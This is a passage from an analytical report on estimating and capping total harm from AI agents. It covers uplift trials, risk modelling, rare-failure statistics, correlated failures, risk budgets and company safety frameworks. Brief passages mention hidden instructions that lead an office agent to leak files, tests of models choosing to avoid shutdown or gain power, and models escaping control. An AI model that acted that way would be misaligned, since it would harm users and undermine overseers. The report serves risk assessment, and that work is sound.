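| Attackers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 24 | 240 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 4% |
| Average loss per success | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 6,000 | 48,000 |
| Total loss per year | $600 million | $2.4 billion |

Agents therefore add $1.8 billion a year, quadrupling the total harm. The success rate falls because agents make more careless attempts than a skilled team would, and the average loss from a successful attack halves because cheap attempts make smaller companies worth attacking. These changes reduce the expected loss per attempt from $5,000 to $2,000, so an assessor who tested one attempt at a time would wrongly conclude that agents had made criminals less dangerous.

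The table also assumes that the number of attackers stays the same. If agents enabled another 2,500 people to carry out attacks just as successfully, the total would rise to $3.6 billion. On the other hand, 48,000 successful attacks would probably hit some companies twice, and a company that has just paid one ransom may be unable to pay another.

Estimates of harm from accidents also need a baseline, which is the harm people would have caused doing the same work. Suppose that clerks would otherwise have done the same 73 billion office tasks and made the same $2,000 mistake once in 200,000 tasks. Their mistakes would have cost $730 million, so the agents, whose mistakes cost $1.46 billion, add $730 million. If the clerks would have made the mistake once in 50,000 tasks, the baseline is $2.92 billion and the agents reduce the harm by $1.46 billion. Incident reports about agents would be identical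 in both cases. Firms also give agents work that nobody did before, and those tasks have no human mistakes to subtract.

### What uplift studies measure

To replace the assumptions in the intrusion case, an assessor needs to know how much agents change what attackers achieve. According to NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, human uplift studies measure whether an AI system meaningfully improves people's ability to carry out tasks, relative to a "status quo". These studies are usually randomised controlled trials that compare participants who work with the AI system against a baseline group who work without it.

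NAAIMES lists propensity evaluations separately. The office-agent case requires those instead, because there is no attacker whose success could improve.

US guidance on uplift is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of a guide, SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026, with comments open until February 22. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that federal agencies write "SI" instead of "AI" because of Executive Order 14434. An assessor who follows the SP 2400-801 draft should record which version they used.

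Researchers have also proposed standards. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, start from four kinds of validity that social scientists already use, and add a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability. In the intrusion case, the four kinds raise different problems:

- Statistical validity depends on having enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 5% to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 attempts in each group. A tenfold difference in the time per attempt would show up in a much smaller trial.
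- Internal validity concerns whether the AI system caused the difference. If members of the control group secretly use a chatbot at home, the trial will underestimate uplift.
- Construct validity concerns whether the trial measures the right thing. A trial that records only success per attempt would miss the effect of making ten times as many attempts.
- External validity concerns whether the result holds elsewhere. Students in a laboratory may give up sooner than criminals who expect to earn $50,000.

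Models also change faster than trials can finish, so by the time a result is published, few people may still use the model it describes. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and collected solutions to such problems. These include standard libraries of tasks and testing software with numbered versions, which let another team repeat the study on a newer model. Researchers also can't ask participants to attack a real company, so trials of harmful tasks usually have to test parts of an attack in a safe setting.

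The added harm estimated from a trial result depends on how much work each attempt requires beyond what the trial measured. Suppose a trial finds that an agent cuts the work in one attempt from ten hours to one. An attacker with 240 hours a year could then make 240 attempts instead of 24, as the calculation assumed, and the added harm would be $1.8 billion. But suppose each attempt also takes five hours of work that the agent can't do, such as negotiating with the victim. Making 24 attempts without an agent would then take 360 hours, and an attacker with an agent could make only 60 attempts in that time. At a 4% success rate and a $50,000 loss per success, the total harm would be $600 million, the same as without agents, so the added harm would be zero.

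### Modelling an attack step by step

To use measurements of an attack's parts, an assessor needs a model of the whole attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building sets out the path from a first event to the harm, and risk estimation gives each step a likelihood and a severity.

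Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed a six-step method for doing this with numbers. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks as follows:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the range of possible attacks.
2. Divide each scenario into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
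3. Estimate the baseline, with little or no use of AI, from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how much AI helps an attacker.
5. Estimate how those indicators change the inputs of the model, such as the chance that a step succeeds.
6. Combine all the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a range of possible totals with their probabilities, so the assessor doesn't need to know any input exactly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites uncertainty intervals for expected annual damage as an example of the output. It adds that assessors can use the results to identify bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back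 most.

For example, the 5% success rate in the intrusion case could come from a 20% chance of getting into a network, a 50% chance of then reaching a valuable machine, and a 50% chance of then copying the data unnoticed. A model that made the first step certain to succeed would multiply the overall rate by five, while making either later step certain would only double it. Tests of a new model should therefore concentrate on the first step.

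Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is the chance of success *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who succeed at each of three steps 90% of the time, and the other half are beginners who succeed at each step 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The actual success rate is about 36%, nearly three times higher, because the attackers who reach the second step are mostly experts.

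The weakest part of the method is the source of its uplift figures. Barrett and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift for one scenario over several rounds. To produce more estimates, they experimented with using language models as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A reviewer can remove absurd answers but may easily miss underestimates that each look reasonable. The simulation would then give a narrow range around a total that is too low.

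Murray and colleagues acknowledge that quantitative risk modelling for AI is still at an early stage. Even so, the method requires an assessor to state each assumption, so a critic can dispute the 20% for the first step without rejecting the whole estimate.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The office-agent calculation assumed one harmful event in 100,000 tasks. Showing that the true rate is no higher takes far more trials than most tests include.

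If *p* is the true probability of failure, the chance that *m* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. After a clean test, the testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject satisfies:

*(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *m* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is:

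*p ≈ 3 / m*

By the statistical rule of three, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 in total. At five minutes of human checking per trial, 300,000 trials would take 25,000 hours to check.

If a test of 3,000 tasks finds no harmful events, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Across 73 billion tasks a year, that could still mean up to 73 million harmful events and a loss of $146 billion. Even if the full 300,000 trials found none, the loss could still be as high as the $1.46 billion in the original calculation.

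The trials also have to be independent and resemble real work. Running 300 tasks 1,000 times each does not produce 300,000 independent trials. If an agent fails only when two departments share a folder, and none of the 300 tasks includes a shared folder, repeating them will not reveal the fault.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so repeating a request can reveal harmful answers that a single attempt misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but across 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of the difference between the two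 models.

Generating ten thousand answers to every request takes too much computation for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected their estimate for the higher rate. Suppose the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give certain harmful answers. If 50 of its 500 answers are of this kind, each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original is 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000.

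The method matched ordinary repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the inside of the model, which outside assessors often lack. Harmless-looking changes to a request's wording shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

### Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures from a test in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For each request, they estimate the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even at one in a million, when a tester would see only safe answers. If *pᵢ* is the probability for request *i*, and the model answers each of *n* requests once, the chance of at least one failure is:

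*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

With 100,000 requests and a 1 in 100,000 probability of failure for each, the probability *P* of at least one failure is about 63%. The chance of a failure can be high even if each request is very unlikely to cause one. A few requests often account for much of the risk, so the method focuses on how the highest failure probability of any single request grows as the number of requests increases.

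Suppose the highest probability is about one in a million (10^6) in a set of 100 requests and one in 100,000 (10^5) in a set of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, or by a sixth. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests. For 10,000 requests, the exponent would be about 4.2, or a probability of roughly 1 in 15,000. Jones and colleagues estimate the trend by fitting a straight line to the ten highest results, after converting them to a suitable scale. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

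They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a normal distribution.

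Forecasts of *P* itself, made from 1,000 requests, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. Such forecasts may be accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

Another experiment is closer to the office-agent case. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model the role of an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model that answers such questions well may still behave badly during a long task with real tools.

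All these forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and the test and deployment requests came from the same source. Forecasting from 100,000 test tasks to the 73 billion in the office-agent case would require extending the line by a factor of 730,000. Users also invent new kinds of work after release, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

Later work shows how much the source of the requests matters. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the result for 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only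 about eight times larger.

Forecasts can be too low for two reasons. The highest probabilities may grow faster than a straight line predicts, or real use may include a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. If one message in 100 million makes a model fail, a test with a million messages will probably contain none of them, while ten billion messages in real use will contain about 100. When the common messages reveal little about the rare ones, no forecasting method can correct for their absence from the test.

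Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly use a small set of tasks to forecast the worst results on a larger set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. On the toxic messages, the typical improvement was about threefold for the one model they describe in most detail. Only developers can use this approach, so it doesn't help an outside assessor with a finished model.

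These methods are most useful when one failure would be a disaster and the main question is whether it will happen at all. When failures are frequent but each does little harm, as in the office-agent case, total harm depends on the average probability of failure over all tasks, and a large sample of real tasks will usually give a better estimate than a forecast for the worst task.

### Failures that happen together

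Expected harm is an average, so two groups of deployments with the same expected harm can have very different worst months. Suppose one million deployments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any month, so that an average of 100 fail per month. If they fail independently, the number of failures will be close to 100 every month. If they share a fault that makes them all fail at once, none will fail in most months, but all one million will fail in about one month in 10,000.

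The variance measures how far the monthly number of failures tends to be from that average. With *p* now standing for the chance that one deployment fails in a month, and *ρ* (rho) for the correlation between any two deployments, it is:

*Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

The variance of the total is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for each deployment and *ρp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of deployments. Since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of deployments, even a tiny correlation matters in a large population.

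The standard deviation is about 10 failures when *ρ* is zero and about 10,000 when *ρ* is one. Even a correlation of 0.0001 raises it to about 100. In a trial with 1,000 deployments, a correlation that small would raise the variance by only 10%, and the testers would almost certainly not notice it.

An assessor also cannot take *ρ* from the studies of algorithmic monoculture, which measured whether models give the same wrong answers to test questions. Two models that would make the same mistake on a confusing invoice may still fail in different months, because the firms that use them may receive such invoices at different times.

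Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants compare such risks with an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of people harmed, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, how often an event harms at least that many. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales. For the one million deployments, with failed deployments in place of people, the curves would pass through these points:

| Failures in one month | If deployments fail independently | If they all fail together |
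|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Every month | Once in 10,000 months |
| At least 100 | About every second month | Once in 10,000 months |
| At least 130 | About once in 440 months | Once in 10,000 months |
| At least 150 | About once in 500,000 months | Once in 10,000 months |
| All 1,000,000 | Practically never | Once in 10,000 months |

The curve for independent failures stays high and level until about 80 failures, then drops steeply. The curve for shared failure starts 10,000 times lower but stays level up to one million failures. On linear axes, the area under each curve is the average number of failures, and the two areas are equal. An assessor who reports only the average would therefore give both cases the same score.

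Shared failure is worse mainly because each failure causes a larger loss when many others happen at the same time. Suppose specialists can restore 1,000 deployments a month. They can fix 100 failures in a few days, but a million would take them 83 years. If a failure costs $2,000 when help comes quickly and $20,000 when it doesn't, independent failures cost an average of $200,000 a month and shared failures $2 million. The calculation with a fixed *h* leaves out this tenfold difference, which belongs in the correction *I*.

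Shared failures also give less warning. If one million deployments fail independently, causing 100 failures a month, the developer sees the fault almost immediately and can start to fix it. If the deployments can only fail together, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a failure. They also count as only one trial each month, however many tasks they complete. By the rule of three, testers would therefore need 30,000 months, or 2,500 years, without a failure to show that the monthly chance is below 1 in 10,000.

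One advantage of a shared cause is that a single update can remove the fault from every deployment if somebody finds it before it does any damage. Unrelated faults would each need a separate repair.

### Common errors in the total

Double counting can happen even when every report is accurate. If a company loses $50,000 in a break-in and its insurer pays back $30,000, an assessor who adds their reported losses will record $80,000, although together they lost $50,000. An assessor can also count the same event under two categories. For example, when a criminal's hidden instructions make an office agent leak files, the leak may be recorded as both misuse and an agent error. An assessor can avoid both problems by giving each event one identification number and assigning each loss to only one party.

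A total can also be too low because it leaves out what people spend to avoid harm. If companies respond to intrusion agents by spending another $1 billion a year on security, and annual losses from attacks fall by $800 million, the agents cost society $200 million more a year, but a total that counts only losses would show a decrease.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the estimate. Suppose that, without one particular model, criminals in the intrusion case would switch to rival agents and make 220 attempts a year each instead of 240. At the same success rate and average loss, they would still cause $2.2 billion of harm, so this model adds only $200 million. Its developer can use that figure to help decide whether to release it. For a government estimating how much harm all agents add, the figure is still $1.8 billion.

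Tests often use tasks unlike those in real deployments, and the resulting error can be larger than all the other errors combined. In the cyber tests of 2026, the rates of uninstructed actions differed by a factor of nearly 5,000, largely because the conditions differed. A better method is to draw test tasks at random from the logs of real deployments, with private details removed, and to keep the unusual ones that a tester might otherwise discard.

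Some harms have no common unit. Suppose that one kind of agent causes $1.46 billion of losses a year and no deaths, while another causes $1 billion of losses and 20 deaths. If the assessor values each death at $10 million, the second kind costs $1.2 billion and looks less harmful than the first. At $25 million, it costs $1.5 billion and looks more harmful. Governments put a money value on preventing deaths when they plan roads, but the choice of value is partly ethical, and readers cannot see it in a single total. The hours that applicants lose in the filing case raise the same difficulty, since an hour's delay harms somebody who is about to be evicted much more than somebody who wants to object to a neighbour's garage. An assessor should therefore report money, deaths and waiting time separately, and show any conversion between them as an assumption that readers can change.

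## Deciding how much total harm is acceptable and who must reduce it

The office-agent calculation gave a loss of $1.46 billion a year, but no calculation can determine whether that is too much. Someone has to choose a limit and decide whether it applies to each model or to all models together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers mostly accept or reject a model's risks one at a time and often have no explicit rule for its total risk. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

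Other industries have ways of combining risks, such as taking a weighted sum or accepting an increase in one risk if another falls by at least as much. There is little research on whether these methods work for AI, where the harms range from stolen money to lost privacy.

### Four rules applied to one release

Suppose that 20 equally popular models run the office agents, so each causes $73 million of the $1.46 billion in annual harm. A developer wants to release another model, which would add $73 million a year. Whether the developer may release it depends on the rule for limiting total harm.

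| Rule | What it limits | Result for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What one model can do | Passes, because deleting files takes little ability |
| Marginal-risk limit of 5% | The harm a model adds to existing harm | Passes, because it adds exactly 5% |
| Expected-harm limit of $100 million per model | The average yearly harm from one model | Passes, because it causes $73 million |
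| Risk budget of $100 million for society | The yearly harm from all models | Fails, because the total is already 14.6 times the budget |

A capability threshold is the easiest of these rules to apply before release because the developer doesn't have to forecast how many people will use or misuse the model. But capability is only a rough measure of harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds don't account for external factors such as the number and skill of attackers, which makes it hard to justify the safeguards attached to each threshold.

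A limit on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, concentrates effort where a developer can make a difference. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model does more than substitute for similarly effective existing tools. An increase in risk is also easier to measure than the absolute risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The weakness of such a limit is its baseline, which a developer can choose to suit itself and which rises as other models come out.

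A limit on expected harm accounts for how often harm occurs and how bad it is, and measures different kinds of attack in the same unit. People can also compare estimates of expected harm with actual harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when yearly figures show no change, which would be a good reason to review the model. However, the inputs are often guesses, and an average doesn't show how bad the worst month could be. A limit on each AI model also allows total harm to grow with the number of models.

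Only a risk budget limits total harm directly, by setting a maximum and dividing it among the systems or parties that cause the harm. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) gives a formal version for a single AI system, with separate allowances for its data, hardware and models. The system complies if its total risk stays within the sum of the allowances, so one part can exceed its share when another leaves room. Among companies, the same rule would resemble a market in pollution permits, in which a developer that reduces harm cheaply can sell its unused share. A risk budget is difficult to run because somebody has to choose the maximum, divide it and measure what everyone has used.

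### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation regulators have done this for decades. In the United States, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. European guidance on certifying large aircraft explains how officials got from the accident record to a number that small:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
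2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Officials decided that new designs should do no worse.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could each be catastrophic.
4. They divided the allowance equally, which gives each failure one in a billion hours.

The assumption of 100 failures was arbitrary, but the order of the steps matters more. Officials first decided how many accidents to accept from all systems together, then worked out how much each part could contribute. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible failures, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, the total risk would be ten times the accepted level even though every part met its limit.

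This limit is a rate per flight hour, so it does not cap the number of accidents. If people fly twice as much, the same rate produces twice as many accidents. A risk budget for agents could instead cap the total harm in a year, and the permitted rate would then have to fall as use grew.

Manufacturers can't confirm a one-in-a-billion rate by flying, so they rely partly on redundancy. By the rule of three, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of flight. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

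Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that AI regulation has no equivalent to the aviation limit. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. Statistical tests would then check whether a system meets that limit. This separates the political decision about how much harm to accept from the technical task of measurement. Their tests cover random variation in a system's inputs but not deliberate attacks, so the approach suits the office-agent case better than the intrusion case.

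### A limit for office agents

Suppose a regulator limits the total harm from all office agents to $100 million a year. At $2,000 per harmful event, that allows 50,000 events a year, or one per 1.46 million tasks if the agents do 73 billion tasks. The assumed rate is one per 100,000 tasks, so harm would have to fall by about 93% to meet the limit.

To show that agents meet this limit, testers would need about 4.4 million trials without a failure. At five minutes of human checking per trial, this would take 365,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 200 people. If the number of tasks doubled, the permitted rate would halve and testers would need twice as many trials.

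Redundancy can make the problem manageable, and it gives developers and deployers separate duties. The regulator could require developers to show that their agents attempt a harmful action in no more than one task in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without a harmful attempt. Firms that use the agents would need permissions and approval steps that stop at least 14 of every 15 such attempts. Together, the two requirements would allow at most one harmful event per 1.5 million tasks, just within the limit. Testers could check the firms' controls by provoking harmful attempts, and about 45 stopped in a row would be enough to show the 14-in-15 rate.

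The sum is accurate only if the controls are as likely to stop a real attempt as one provoked in a test. If a firm uses the same model to do the work and to approve it, the model may misread the same confusing instruction in both roles. Controls also differ between firms, so a test at one firm is weak evidence of how well another firm's controls work.

The regulator must also decide how to divide the $100 million among developers. If it divides the budget in proportion to each developer's share of tasks, every developer gets the same limit of one event per 1.46 million tasks. If it gives 20 developers $5 million each, a developer with 1% of the tasks may cause one event per 292,000 tasks, while a developer with 30% may cause only one per 8.8 million. Equal shares would help small companies compete but would allow them to sell less reliable agents.

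A single limit may be too abrupt when nobody knows the total harm precisely. Britain's nuclear industry uses two limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. For office agents, a regulator might reject more than $1 billion of harm a year, leave firms alone below $100 million, and require every reasonable precaution in between.

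### How a moving baseline lets harm grow

If a rule lets each new model add up to 5% to the existing risk, and ten developers in turn release models that each add the full 5%, the total risk rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). In the intrusion case, yearly losses would rise from $600 million to $977 million, even though every developer obeyed the rule and reported an increase of only 5%.

A percentage also doesn't show the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But an absolute limit for each release doesn't stop total harm from growing either. If ten releases each added a permitted $30 million, losses would still rise by 50%.

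A fixed baseline would prevent this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use, and warns that with the newer baseline each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. With the older baseline, the developer of the second model in the example would have to report a 10.25% increase, which is above the limit.

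Fixing the baseline is unfair to later developers. The first developer would use up the whole allowance, and the second would have to stay out of the market even if it added no more harm than the first. The regulator therefore soon has to decide how to divide the allowance among developers, as it would with a risk budget.

There is still a reasonable argument for comparing a model with its rivals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also says that a comparison at release does not show how much harm an open-weight model could cause after other people modify it. Nobody can withdraw such a model if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

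### Company policies that refer to rivals

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing risk.

| Company and version | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
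| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust its security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Counts a model as critical only if the harmful scenario would not happen without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
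| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, which might include other models |

Only the first three policies allow the company to relax protections because a rival has weaker ones. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a rival's release could instead affect whether a model reaches a threshold. The result may be the same, but outsiders are less likely to notice because the company never has to announce that it has relaxed its protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's risk assessment for depending on how much risk other companies tolerate.

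OpenAI attaches the strictest conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promises to confirm rigorously that the risk has changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. But if each developer keeps its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer, all of them can still end up with weak safeguards.

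Anthropic has since replaced the version in the table. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The Centre for the Governance of AI thought it better to be honest about such limits than to retain promises that a company won't keep, but it worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

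Developers justify these clauses by arguing that stricter safeguards achieve little when an equally capable model is available without them. According to Williams and colleagues, this would be true in the intrusion case only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because two models with different strengths can help an attacker more than either alone. The developer also has to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, and some of them may be secret.

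The argument fails for accidents. If the developer of a popular office agent relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so, its customers have more records deleted by accident, and the rival's customers are no better off. The argument also fails for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

### A common threshold based on expected harm

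If every developer had to meet the same minimum standard, none could use a less careful rival as an excuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes such minimums for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. For cyberattacks, it calculates the harm that AI adds as in the intrusion case, adds up the results for different kinds of attack, and multiplies the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

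Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI. They calculate that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion. Their limit is $1 billion, a figure they take from California's SB 53. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring. They calculate that only internal company use clearly met the limit in June 2026, though tightly restricted access might also meet it if independent audits confirmed that the restrictions worked.

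These amounts are very uncertain. The $500 billion baseline has a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the exposure factors are assumptions. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most advanced. But even if defenders prevented all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain. With a baseline of $100 billion, the added harm would still be about $13.6 billion, so the harm from public access exceeds the limit in both cases.

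The choice of $1 billion is harder to defend. SB 53 applies this figure to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's total and present it only as a reference for the order of magnitude. A yearly limit of $1 billion is very strict, at 0.2% of the assumed baseline. Since estimates of the baseline differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, nobody could tell from damage figures whether a model had added $1 billion.

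The proposed trigger avoids these problems because it does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, from start to finish within a fixed computing budget. This rule would have treated GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, alike. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which did better on the same simulation.

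Anterola and colleagues want to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A stricter rule, such as a lower end above 5%, would solve this, but they would have to justify choosing 5%. The trigger is also out of date for the leading models, which now complete much harder ranges. The proposal's higher levels, which cover finding new flaws and attacking well-defended targets, matter more now.

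For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to support any number. For AI research, they propose watching for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of estimating harm. None of the thresholds would be enforceable yet. SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. Enforcing a shared minimum would require an authority with the power to audit every company.

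The limits would still apply to one model at a time. If five equally capable models were public, adding up five estimates of $67.9 billion would count many of the same attacks more than once. A regulator that wanted to limit total harm to society would need a single estimate of the harm from all five models together.

### Safety buffers borrowed from banking

Before 2008, bank regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to risks that built up across many banks. Rules introduced after the financial crisis require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, with extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger others. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for the AI that developers use inside their own companies. In place of capital, the system would use safety measures such as network isolation, limits on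 tools, slower deployment and independent audits.

The size of the buffer depends mainly on a score that multiplies the computing power used to train the model by its autonomy and its reach, which is the share of other systems and users it could affect. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. If a company raises an agent's autonomy from 0.2 to 0.8 and its reach from 0.1 to 0.5, the score becomes 20 times higher without any change to the model. A capability threshold would not detect this increase. Mehta also sets a minimum reach for very capable models, so that an isolated one does not count as harmless.

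The buffer also depends on how many hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. A model with little testing or erratic behaviour needs a larger buffer. Testing hours count for more when the testers are independent or have full access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. Requirements would also tighten when capabilities across the industry advance quickly and relax when progress slows.

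Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. If every company doubled the number of systems its agents could affect, the reach scores would stay the same. Mehta regards this relative scoring as an advantage, but it has the same effect as a moving baseline. Measuring reach against a fixed year would avoid that effect.

Companies would also have an incentive to lower their scores without lowering the risk. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models, and regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's estimate could fall below a standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits for AI.

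Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Nobody can add up capability the way auditors can check a balance sheet, and there is no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending if an AI system spreads out of control. Mehta has not yet tested the buffers, and they would not cover the office-agent case unless regulators extended them from internal systems to products.

### Intolerable risk and margins of safety

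Some harms may be so severe that no trade-off can justify them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance on setting these thresholds. It covers discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and recommends that thresholds account for both single catastrophes and small harms that compound.

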